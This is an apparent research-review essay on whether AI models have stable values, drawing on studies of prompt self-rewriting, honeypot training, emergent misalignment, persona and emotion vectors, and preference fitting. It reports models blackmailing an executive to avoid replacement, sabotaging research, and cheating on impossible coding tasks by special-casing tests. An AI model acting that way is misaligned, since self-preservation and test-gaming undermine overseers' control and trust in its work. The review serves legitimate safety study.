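| Model | Debate: stated position | Debate: actions | Reading: stated position | Reading: actions |
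|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |

The debate figures probably exaggerate how easily these models changed their minds in ordinary use. The researchers looked for questions on which models disagree, and such questions often have reasonable arguments on both sides. Some answers might also have changed if the researchers had simply asked the same question twice. GPT-5 moved an average of 29.2 points on a 0-to-100 scale of agreement, a large shift but not usually a complete reversal.

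Even so, the results are evidence against locating a model's stable values in its stated moral judgements. The models' actions were not clearly steadier. GPT-5 changed what it said more often than what it did, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the opposite. In longer conversations, stated positions changed early and then levelled off, but actions kept changing.

A model that changes its position because of a good argument may still be applying the same standards, as the night nurse did. Geng and colleagues found some evidence against this explanation. In a smaller test, they hid the sentences in the reading that were most closely related to each question. With 200 sentences hidden, Grok 4 still changed its position in 90 per cent of cases after reading conservative texts. The researchers conclude that the texts' general tone and framing had more effect than particular information. But they chose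 the sentences by similarity of meaning, so they may have missed relevant arguments, such as one about freedom that applies to gun control without mentioning guns.

The study measured the models' positions immediately after each task, so it doesn't show how long the changes last. The changes came from text in the session and did not alter the models' weights. A new conversation without that text would start from the old position, unless the system had stored a summary in its memory.

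### Which beliefs hold firm

A model may be equally confident of two claims but give one up much more easily. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that gives similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but whose belief about Oslo is more fragile because it also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible.

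They defined a belief's stability as the share of other statements the model doesn't reject that it can suppose true while still holding the belief. If there are 200 such statements and the belief stays above the model's threshold for believing something in 150 cases, its stability is 0.75. To estimate this, they used truth probes, as Sturgeon and colleagues did, but added a third category for statements that are neither true nor false. They then applied a similar probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P".

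Across 12 open models, typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. How strongly a model held a belief explained less than half of the variation in stability. The researchers then paired beliefs that a model held about equally strongly and challenged it three times on each. The less stable belief moved more, on average, in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the differences were small and only 11 were clearly distinguishable from zero.

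These were all factual beliefs. One could try the same measure on a claim such as "a patient's comfort matters more than a quiet ward", and see how many other claims would destabilize it. But Dies and colleagues trained their probes on statements with known answers, and it is unclear who would supply the answers for values. High stability is also not always good because, as they point out, a false belief that resists all evidence would score very well.

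### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Each of the 54 runs began with an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tried it out in conversations, and then either adopted it or declared that it had finished. In some runs the model could do as it liked, while in others its task was to make itself happier or better.

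The models differed most in when they stopped. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared themselves finished in every run, usually after a few versions. GPT-4o did so in only one of its nine runs, and in another it was still making changes at version 101. The Claude models' stated reason for stopping was that their tests had found nothing to improve, so their stopping doesn't clearly support the argument that agents protect their goals.

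Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. No model wrote itself a value that favoured deception, power or harm. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values directly, without any rewriting, each model's answers resembled its own final prompts more than another model's. The models' descriptions of themselves were much less stable. When trying to become happier, GPT-4o had stopped mentioning that it was an AI by its tenth version, and Gemini 3 Pro called itself the Weaver, then the Gardener, then the Resonator, criticising each predecessor.

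The values were not perfectly steady either. In 22 of the 54 runs, a model at some point dropped all the words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty from its prompt. But this may mean little. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with an eight-word prompt: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It no longer mentioned helpfulness, yet the model did as well in its own tests as it had with a longer prompt.

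It is also unsurprising that the same values kept coming back, because the same network wrote every version and rewriting a prompt doesn't change its weights. The experiment shows that a model's habits of describing itself can survive a hundred revisions of a text, but it can't show whether the model's values would survive changes to the network.

A model's stated values also don't show how it will act. Stroganov checked 20 of GPT-4o's revisions by having the model answer the same question under the old prompt and the new one, then judge the two answers without knowing which was which. Its verdict changed every time the answers were swapped, so it had no reliable preference for either. GPT-4o had replaced about 30 per cent of the prompt's words in each revision, apparently without affecting its answers. If wording and conduct are this loosely connected, a model's conduct might also change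 without any change in its stated values.

An agent's goals could change in effect through an ontology shift, which is a change in the concepts it uses to understand the world. A system could keep the instruction "avoid harming people" for years while its memory accumulated conclusions about who counts as a person and what counts as harm. Asking it to list its values would not reveal the change. To detect it, researchers would need to give a system lasting memory, let it work for several months, and regularly ask it to decide borderline cases, such as whether to switch off life support for a patient who will never wake up. They would also need to observe what it did when avoiding harm meant failing at its task.

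## What changes an AI system's character in training

Unlike rewriting a prompt, training changes a model's weights. Researchers have used training and steering to find out what has to change for a model to behave differently in situations it wasn't trained on. Changing a habit should mostly affect behavior in situations like those in training, while changing the model's core, if it has one, should affect its conduct much more widely.

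### Good conduct, with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing engineers to prevent a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to correct this in its own models. The researchers measured the problem with honeypots, scenarios that give a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In the three tests, the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 22 per cent of the time on average.

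Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test. The assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave in every one, but this training reduced the rate of misconduct only to 15 per cent. The researchers then generated new answers with an extra instruction to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned only from the answers, which now discussed ethics more often. The rate fell to about 3 per cent. Results were similar when all the training sets had 8,000 examples, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

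Two training answers show what the instruction changed. In the one written without it, an assistant that inspects ships weighs its assigned goals at length but rejects sabotaging a rival system in a single sentence. In the one written with it, an assistant that could alter performance data recognises that this would falsify records. It also thinks the company's measure is unfair and decides to say so through the proper channels. Both assistants behave well, but only the second explains its reasons at length. These explanations appear in the answer users see because Kutasov and colleagues had turned off the model's separate chain of thought.

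The most surprising result came from examples in which users asked the assistant for advice about their own dilemmas and the assistant itself faced no temptation. In one, a user who designs cyber defences for a power grid says that attacks now move faster than staff can approve countermeasures, and asks whether to let the system act alone on more than 10 per cent of the network. The assistant declines to pick a number, says that operations staff and perhaps regulators should be involved, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

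Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot examples, which had reduced the rate to about 1 per cent. The advice also reduced misbehaviour more in a broader assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

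This is some of the best evidence for the view that an agent's stable values lie in its judgement. The training examples contained no temptation for the assistant, so it could not have learned a habit of refusing temptation from them. A standard such as "don't evade oversight just because it is slow" could carry over, because it applies equally to a user's choices and the assistant's own.

But giving reasons was not enough. A Claude model drafted the advice with access to part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Another copy then compared the draft with the constitution and rewrote it. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no extra training. The first drafts presumably gave reasons too, so something about the quality of the rewritten answers mattered, but the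 experiment doesn't isolate what.

### Documents and stories about the intended character

Kutasov and colleagues also taught the constitution without conversations. They had Claude write blog posts, podcast transcripts and other documents that discussed it, along with stories about AI systems that behaved admirably. Training on this material before the usual conversational training cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Many described how the character set boundaries, coped with self-criticism or stayed calm in ordinary difficult conversations. The stories therefore provided reasons, a character and a temperament together. Kutasov and colleagues accept that any stories about kind and ethical AI might have worked as well.

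The improvement survived later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behaved well, and another on documents about systems that behaved badly. It then trained both copies to reason, mostly on maths and code. The first copy did better on multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents. In more realistic conversations and tasks, the two usually behaved about equally well, though the first did better on a blackmail test.

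OpenAI's documents also included the reasons each system had rejected the alternative, which is further evidence that reasons do not always have a wide effect. But OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Kutasov and colleagues trained on their documents and then rewarded harmless behaviour. Documents may give a model a disposition that lasts only if later training uses it.

### Did the reasons do the work?

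Good reasons are also evidence about the person who gives them. A clerk who turns down a bribe and explains how taking it would harm her clients reveals more about herself than one who just says no. According to the persona selection model, training on such explanations makes the Assistant more like a conscientious character. That character would behave well in new situations, whether or not it relied on those particular reasons.

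Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. This favours the explanation because the ethical considerations were the same under any name. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and drew on what it had learned about AI from science fiction. However, they tested this on the original model, so we would still need to know whether a model trained on the advice also behaves worse under another name.

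A transcript from a model trained on the advice gives some support to the view that values lie in reasoning. Faced with a chance to blackmail an executive, the model listed five options and noted that the company's leaders had approved its replacement. It concluded that they had a right to do so and that it should comply. If its written reasoning reflects what produced the decision, the model must have applied some standard to the case, because a general idea of a good assistant would not contain these details. But in the same passage the model asked what sort of AI system deserves trust, which is a question about character.

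A direct test would train two models on the same good decisions, one with sound reasons in a flat, impersonal voice and the other with warm, high-minded talk that gives no relevant reasons. Without such a test, the results fit the character explanation slightly better, because it also accounts for the effect of names and stories. But the two explanations overlap, since part of being conscientious is giving weight to reasons like these.

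Kutasov and colleagues also found that a model answered differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think". The difference remained after training on high-quality answers, and even Claude Opus 4.5 showed it. They take it as a sign that the model does not fully attach to the Claude persona. The model may have learned a description of Claude without adopting it as a practical identity, much as Ana is a nurse but doesn't value herself as one. Training on documents may teach the description more easily than the identity.

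A model's account of its principles can also change while its behaviour stays the same. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes two ways to make them agree. Developers can train the model's explanations to predict its existing behaviour, or train its behaviour to follow its stated principles. Both methods make the model more consistent, but only the second makes it behave better.

### Emergent misalignment

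Bad conduct can spread as widely as good conduct. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, without warning them. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts. Betley and colleagues trained other models on the same code, but with users who asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Those models showed no broad misalignment in the original tests.

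Since the code was identical, the request must have made the difference. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly puts a security hole in a stranger's program is probably malicious or careless, while someone who supplies one to a teacher who asked for it is being helpful. The result is strong evidence that training can change a model's character by changing what its behaviour implies about who is speaking. But a malicious character also wants to hurt people, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new self-conception or the new desires explain the harm.

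Developers have turned this finding into a technique called inoculation prompting. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) added explicit requests for bad behaviour to the training prompts, and the models learned less of that behaviour while still learning most of the skills the researchers wanted. Another 2025 paper with the same main title found that the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" reduced broad misalignment in several settings, although the narrow behaviour in the training examples remained.

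This protection is incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 after training it on the openly requested insecure code, and found almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions as material for a class, 7.1 per cent of the answers were misaligned, compared with only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o. This suggests GPT-4.1 had learned more than that a teacher's request makes insecure code acceptable, because mentioning a class also made its other answers worse.

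Researchers trained models on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. In other experiments, models inoculated with the "evil assistant" instruction misbehaved when told to be truth-seeking, though the original model did not. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar problem with a made-up word meant to confine bad behaviour to certain contexts. Models often misbehaved even when the prompt negated the instruction containing the word.

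These results support the sceptics who doubt that there is a single core. A model can act like one character on a road trip and another on a fishing trip, much as Mischel and Shoda's boys were aggressive in different situations. But unlike a boy who hits back when teased, the model has no understandable reason to turn malicious when the subject is fish. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. The model's internal activity before the harmful training partly predicted which questions would get misaligned answers.

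### Persona vectors and the Assistant axis

Researchers can use a model's internal activity to measure its character without relying on what it says about itself. For a trait such as malice, they record the activity when the model follows instructions to show the trait and again when it follows instructions to suppress it. The difference between the two averages is called a persona vector. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which these vectors predicted how narrow training would change a model's personality. Adding the vector for evil produced misalignment, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment. Training on insecure code seems to push a model in this existing direction because that fits the examples more efficiently than learning a narrow rule about code.

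*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors for four traits form within the first 0.22 per cent of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model. These early vectors remained largely effective for steering the finished model. This shows that the model keeps its ability to represent a trait, which it can do without coming to show more of that trait in its own behaviour.

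Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, asked where the Assistant fits among the characters a model can play. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, including consultant, jester and ghost, and averaged each model's internal activity for each role. The roles differed most along a scale from fantastical characters to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and the Assistant was near the reviewer and consultant end. They defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the model's usual activity and its average activity across the roles.

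Steering a model away from the Assistant persona made it more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen 3 32B was asked to act as an economist and say where it came from, it normally named the company that developed it, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. Steering models towards the Assistant persona made them less likely to comply when users asked them to play characters who would help with harmful requests.

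The models also drifted without steering. In simulated conversations, they stayed close to the Assistant while helping with code or writing, but moved away from it when users described emotional troubles or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training only loosely tethers models to the Assistant.

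These findings support the view that self-conception is the core, but more as an explanation of conduct than as something that persists. When Lu and colleagues prevented the models' activity from falling below its typical level on the axis, harmful replies to the role-playing requests fell by nearly 60 per cent, with no loss of ability on their tests. The character a model plays therefore does affect its conduct. But a self-conception that changes with the latest message is not very stable. Models playing an angel and a demon were also about equally far from the Assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers, so the axis does not measure goodness.

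### Emotion vectors

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for similar patterns for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They recorded the model's activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions. They call the results emotion vectors and stress that these do not show that the model feels anything.

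The vectors respond to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Just before the reply, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000. This difference depends on recognising that the higher dose is dangerous, so the vector's activation is sensitive to judgement in roughly Scanlon's sense, as a person's fear usually is.

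Sofroniew and colleagues tested the effect on preferences by having the model choose between pairs of 64 activities. From these choices they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher. Steering with that vector while the model processed an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

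This is close to what Byrnes's model predicts, since changing the emotional response to the thought of an option changes how attractive that option is. It supports the view that wants and feelings come first, at least for stated preferences. But steering might also change how the AI interprets an activity, and choosing an option on a list is easier than acting on it.

The tests of behaviour are more convincing. In one, the model was an email assistant called Alex and learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues ran this test on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often. In another test, the model had to write code to sum a list of numbers faster than was possible by honest means. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail or cheated under mild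 steering.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering away from desperation to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common, so the effects didn't depend only on whether an emotion was pleasant. Strong steering towards anger led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage.

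A defender of judgement could fairly object that steered behaviour may not reflect the model's real character. If a stimulant makes a gentle nurse shout at a patient, the shouting doesn't necessarily express the nurse's values. But even without steering, the "desperate" vector was more active in versions of the scenario that produced more blackmail. Affect therefore probably contributes to the model's ordinary behaviour, whether or not the model would endorse it.

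### Passing emotions and lasting dispositions

The emotion vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current passage or the words about to come, and do not seem to represent a lasting mood. According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), when Claude writes a story, the vectors may track a character's emotions and then return to Claude's own at the end. The same vectors also represent the user's emotions.

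Sofroniew and colleagues searched for a more permanent emotional state in the model by training a classifier on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or didn't mention their feelings. The classifier identified the emotions in similar dialogues well above chance. On ordinary documents, however, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training examples. A lasting state might still exist in a form they could not detect, or the model might recover an emotion from earlier text whenever it is needed.

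If a model has no continuous mood, that counts against placing its core in what it currently "feels", but it could still have a stable emotional disposition. A comparison of Sonnet 4.5 before and after post-training suggests that models have something like this. Post-training made patterns such as "brooding" and "reflective" more active and patterns such as "playful" and "exuberant" less active. The changes were very similar on neutral and emotionally difficult prompts (correlation 0.90), so training seems to have altered a general tendency. The study doesn't show how much of the model's later conduct this explains.

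Another finding strengthens the case for affect. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model towards desperation in the coding task, it could cheat without showing emotion in its written reasoning. In one transcript, it calmly noticed that most of the test lists followed a regular pattern, then wrote code that checked only ten numbers before applying a shortcut that would give wrong answers for other lists. Steering away from calm also increased cheating, but with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." In the composed transcript, the model openly described the shortcut but not the influence that had made it more likely. Someone who looked for the model's values only in its reasons would therefore have missed part of the explanation.

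### How widely the effects spread

Nobody has compared reasons, self-description and affect on the same model with the same tests. The 22 per cent rates in the two Anthropic studies, for instance, come from different models and different sets of scenarios. Steering models towards desperation produced the sharpest changes, but these depend on researchers adjusting the model as it runs. The widest lasting changes came from training on text that implied something about the speaker's character, such as insecure code or thoughtful advice. For current models, this favours the view that self-conception is the core of a model's values, if self-conception means the character a model enacts and not just what it says about itself.

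Changes to a model's affect can also have wide effects, though not always the ones developers want. Steering Sonnet 4.5 with the "loving" vector made it more likely to flatter users. When a user said their paintings predicted disasters, the model normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but the steered model encouraged the user to see the predictions as a gift. Steering away from "loving" made it harsher. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia et al., 2026) cites related evidence that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

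To study such side effects, Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time. They then tested each trained model in thousands of scenarios where two values conflicted, to see how learning one value affected the others. Similarity between the models' internal activity when applying two values predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other much better than similarity between the values' written descriptions did, with a correlation of 0.45 compared with 0.05.

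This counts somewhat against the view that judgement is the core, because training on one principle might be expected to strengthen others with a similar meaning. The comparison is a little unfair, since a one-line description leaves out most of what a principle requires, and examples of the values in action also predicted the effects better than descriptions did. Even so, a developer can't rely on the definition of compassion to predict what else will change when a model learns it. The model's behaviour when it acts compassionately, and its internal activity at the time, are better guides.

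## Whether behaviour can separate wants from beliefs

Behaviour depends on both wants and beliefs, and different combinations of the two can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone reading only the drug log could not tell the night nurse from the colleague who had stopped caring.

### The price of an umbrella

Suppose Maya and Tom will each pay at most £1 for an umbrella. If they maximise expected utility, this price equals the probability of rain multiplied by how much they would pay to avoid getting wet. Maya thinks rain is 20 per cent likely and would pay £5 to avoid getting wet, so her price is 0.2 × £5 = £1. Tom thinks rain is 50 per cent likely and would pay £2, so his price is 0.5 × £2 = £1. As long as their beliefs stay the same, no offer of an umbrella will distinguish them.

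Then both hear a forecast they trust, which gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. Maya will now pay up to 0.8 × 5 = £4, and Tom up to 0.8 × 2 = £1.60. An observer who knew neither of them could work backwards from these prices. If Maya will pay £4 when she thinks rain is 80 per cent likely, she must value staying dry at £5, and her earlier price of £1 then shows that she thought rain was 20 per cent likely. So a known change in belief can reveal a want that an observer could not identify from behaviour under fixed beliefs.

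But the observer must know what the forecast made the person believe. If Maya thinks there is an even chance that the forecast is worthless, she will put the probability of rain at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and pay £2.50. An observer who assumed that she trusted it completely would conclude that staying dry is worth only about £3.13 to her.

### When a prize is worth more in some circumstances

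The example also assumes that a pound is worth the same to Maya in rain and sunshine. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that, given an assumption of this kind, exactly one set of probabilities fits a person's choices if those choices obey certain rules. In 1990 Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed how heavily this result depends on the assumption. Economists use the term state-dependent utility for cases where the value of a prize varies with what happens.

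They illustrated this with currencies. In a simple version, exactly one of two events will happen, and a woman is equally willing to bet on either to win a dollar. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she thinks the events are equally likely. Now suppose a dollar will buy 100 yen after the first event and 200 yen after the second. She is then equally willing to bet on the first event to win 100 yen or on the second to win 200 yen. If the yen is what has the same value for her in both cases, she must think the first event is twice as likely as the second, with a probability of 2/3. Her bets are the same either way, so they can't show which currency she values steadily.

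The same trick works in general because expected utility depends only on probabilities multiplied by utilities. If we raise the probability of an event and lower the value of its outcomes to compensate, every choice stays the same.

Watching her respond to evidence doesn't separate the two accounts either. Suppose she sees a sign that is twice as likely to appear before the first event as before the second. Her probability for the first event rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if dollars keep their value, and from 2/3 to 4/5 if yen do. On both accounts, she now treats a dollar after the first event as equal to two dollars after the second. The accounts predict different choices only if we know her final probability. If it is 0.8, a dollar after the first event should be worth four dollars after the second to her if dollars keep their value, but only two if yen do. The umbrella test works because the forecast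 supplies a final probability, while the sign only shifts whatever probability she started with.

*Realism and representations in decision theory* holds that there can still be a fact about which account is right, because two accounts can determine the same preferences and yet differ psychologically if they represent degrees of belief differently. That seems right for people, since the woman could be surprised by one event and not the other, whatever she bet.

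### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

The example of Maya and Tom assumes that both choose sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer without this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation by how much the agent wants it, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They first show that any behaviour fits any reward function, because some planner could produce that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

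A scientist would normally reject such an explanation as contrived and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation, and argue that this makes things worse. Applied to the night nurse, three empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- The nurse wants nothing and just behaves this way.
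- The nurse wants, in each situation, to do exactly what the nurse does.
- The nurse wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always picks the worst action by that standard.

Any complete explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the nurse's conduct, and these explanations contain hardly anything else. The sensible explanation can also be reversed, so that the nurse wants patients to suffer and always chooses what serves that want worst. The reversed version is about as simple as the original because it adds only two minus signs.

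More observation would not help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the nurse would do in every situation, including after reading any trial. The umbrella test therefore needs an assumption about how people choose. If Tom gave forecasts two and a half times the weight they deserve, he would pay £4 while minding the rain only as much as losing £2.

The argument about simplicity is less secure than the first result, because the length of a program depends on the programming language and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support this conjecture by pointing out that a full account of someone's biases would need much detail, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational.

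The theorem is only about behaviour, so evidence from inside an agent might still narrow the possibilities. No brain has room to store a separate response to every situation, which counts against the first empty explanation. The nurse's relief when patients recover, one of Sinhababu's marks of desire, counts against the mirror-image explanation. But it is also an assumption, though a very reasonable one, that relief is a sign that people have got what they wanted.

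### Assumptions that restore an answer

People constantly infer what others want and believe, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions. Psychologists have tried to write some of them down. In a well-known experiment by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe, Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, people watched a student look for lunch on a campus with two parking spaces for food trucks. The student walks past a Korean truck, looks round a corner, sees a Lebanese truck and comes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, which neither truck sold, and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner.

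The researchers model this inference with Bayes' rule:

P(belief, desire | action) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief) × P(desire)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". For each pair of a belief and a desire, an observer estimates how likely the student would be to take that walk if the pair were correct, then weights the estimate by how plausible the belief and the desire were beforehand. A student who wanted Korean food, or who was sure the other space was empty, would have had no reason to walk on. The model gives an answer because it assumes that people mostly do what serves their desires given their beliefs, and that their beliefs depend on what they can see. Similarly, an observer who knew that Maya and Tom had looked at the same grey sky might doubt that their beliefs about rain differed so much.

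The assumption that people choose sensibly apart from random slips is the most fragile. As Armstrong and Mindermann report, Owain Evans and colleagues showed that it can fail when people make the same mistake repeatedly. For instance, an unwilling addict would look like someone who wants the drug. Evans and colleagues instead infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to the near future. This is an improvement, but someone has to decide which patterns count as biases, and that is partly a decision about what the addict really wants. Assumptions that work for people may also be wrong for an AI system, because it didn't evolve and doesn't get hungry.

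### Does every system have wants and beliefs?

Sometimes there may be no separate wants and beliefs for behaviour to reveal. If someone pulls a weight on a spring to one side and lets go, friction will eventually bring it to rest where it was before. We could say that the spring wants the weight to be there. But the spring's force is the only thing in it that carries information about the weight's position, and that same force pulls the weight back. Calling the force a belief, a want or a mixture makes no difference to any prediction. Perhaps minds are only more complicated systems of this kind, and we invented their division into beliefs and wants.

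Beliefs and wants are distinct to the extent that one can change without the other and each can combine with many others. Unlike the spring, a thermostat has parts that can change separately. Holding an ice cube against its thermometer turns the heating on in a warm room without changing the setting. Someone could also change the setting without touching the thermometer, or connect the thermometer to a freezer alarm. Similarly, the nurse's new belief about the sedative affects what the nurse gives patients, tells their families and orders from the pharmacy, and the same belief would help someone who wanted to harm the patients.

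On this reply, the distinction is a matter of degree, and we have to find out how far it applies to language models. Heylighen's claim that models learn knowledge and values together doesn't settle this, because when two things are learned together, one may still change later without the other.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit a utility function at all. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to say which they preferred by answering only "A" or "B", and the researchers swapped the order to reduce the effect of position. They then fitted a utility to each outcome that varies randomly around an average μ with a spread of σ. The probability of preferring x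 to y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, gives 0.5 if the averages are equal and approaches 1 as x gets further ahead.

This formula predicted larger models' choices more accurately. Circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models. When asked free-text questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

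Two further tests concerned beliefs. In the first, the utility of an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the American presidency in 2028, was close to the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their probability. In the second, larger models tended to value a situation according to how likely it was to lead to a good ending, and this pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. The second result is better evidence that models combine something like beliefs with something like wants, because in the first test almost any set of probabilities will give the right average if a model rates all the Democratic candidates about equally.

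The most widely discussed finding was that GPT-4o's choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This preference may reflect a want, but the choices alone don't show that it does. A model might favour saving patients in one country because it assumes that they are younger, or that nobody else will treat them. To test this, researchers could state the patients' ages and chances of other treatment, and see whether the preference disappears.

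### Preferences that don't motivate

Later studies questioned whether such judgements are consistent and whether they influence conduct. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers were consistent, the difference between two prices would equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping the items. The models' answers broke this rule enough that no single utility function could summarise them faithfully. However, the models were judging somebody else's preferences, so the results are only indirect evidence against the models having consistent preferences of their own.

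*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the fitting on seven newer models, though not the strongest available, and correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices not used in the fit. The researchers then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that, if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of other models judged the work without being told which version was which. The table shows how often the panel preferred the first version in each comparison, excluding ties.

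| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

So the models could do better or worse work, but the prospect of an outcome they "preferred" did not reliably change its quality. Even the chance to save 1,000 lives had no more effect than having nothing at stake. This is strong evidence that the fitted utilities fail the explanation test, at least for writing quality.

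It is weaker evidence that the models don't want the outcomes, because a want affects effort only if the agent believes that effort will help. A person who cared deeply about strangers might also ignore a sponsor who offered to save 1,000 of them in return for a good essay. The effect of harmful outcomes suggests that the models took some notice of the offer, but they may only have been reacting to unpleasant words in the prompt.

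### An umbrella test for medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) came close to running the umbrella test. They gave four models cases involving heart disease, diabetes, childhood fever or infant crying. In one conversation, the model estimated the probability that the patient had a condition. In another, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred the decision. From the two answers, they estimated how much weight the model gave to avoiding a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. For example, if missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, a doctor who can't defer should diagnose the illness whenever its probability is above 20 per cent.

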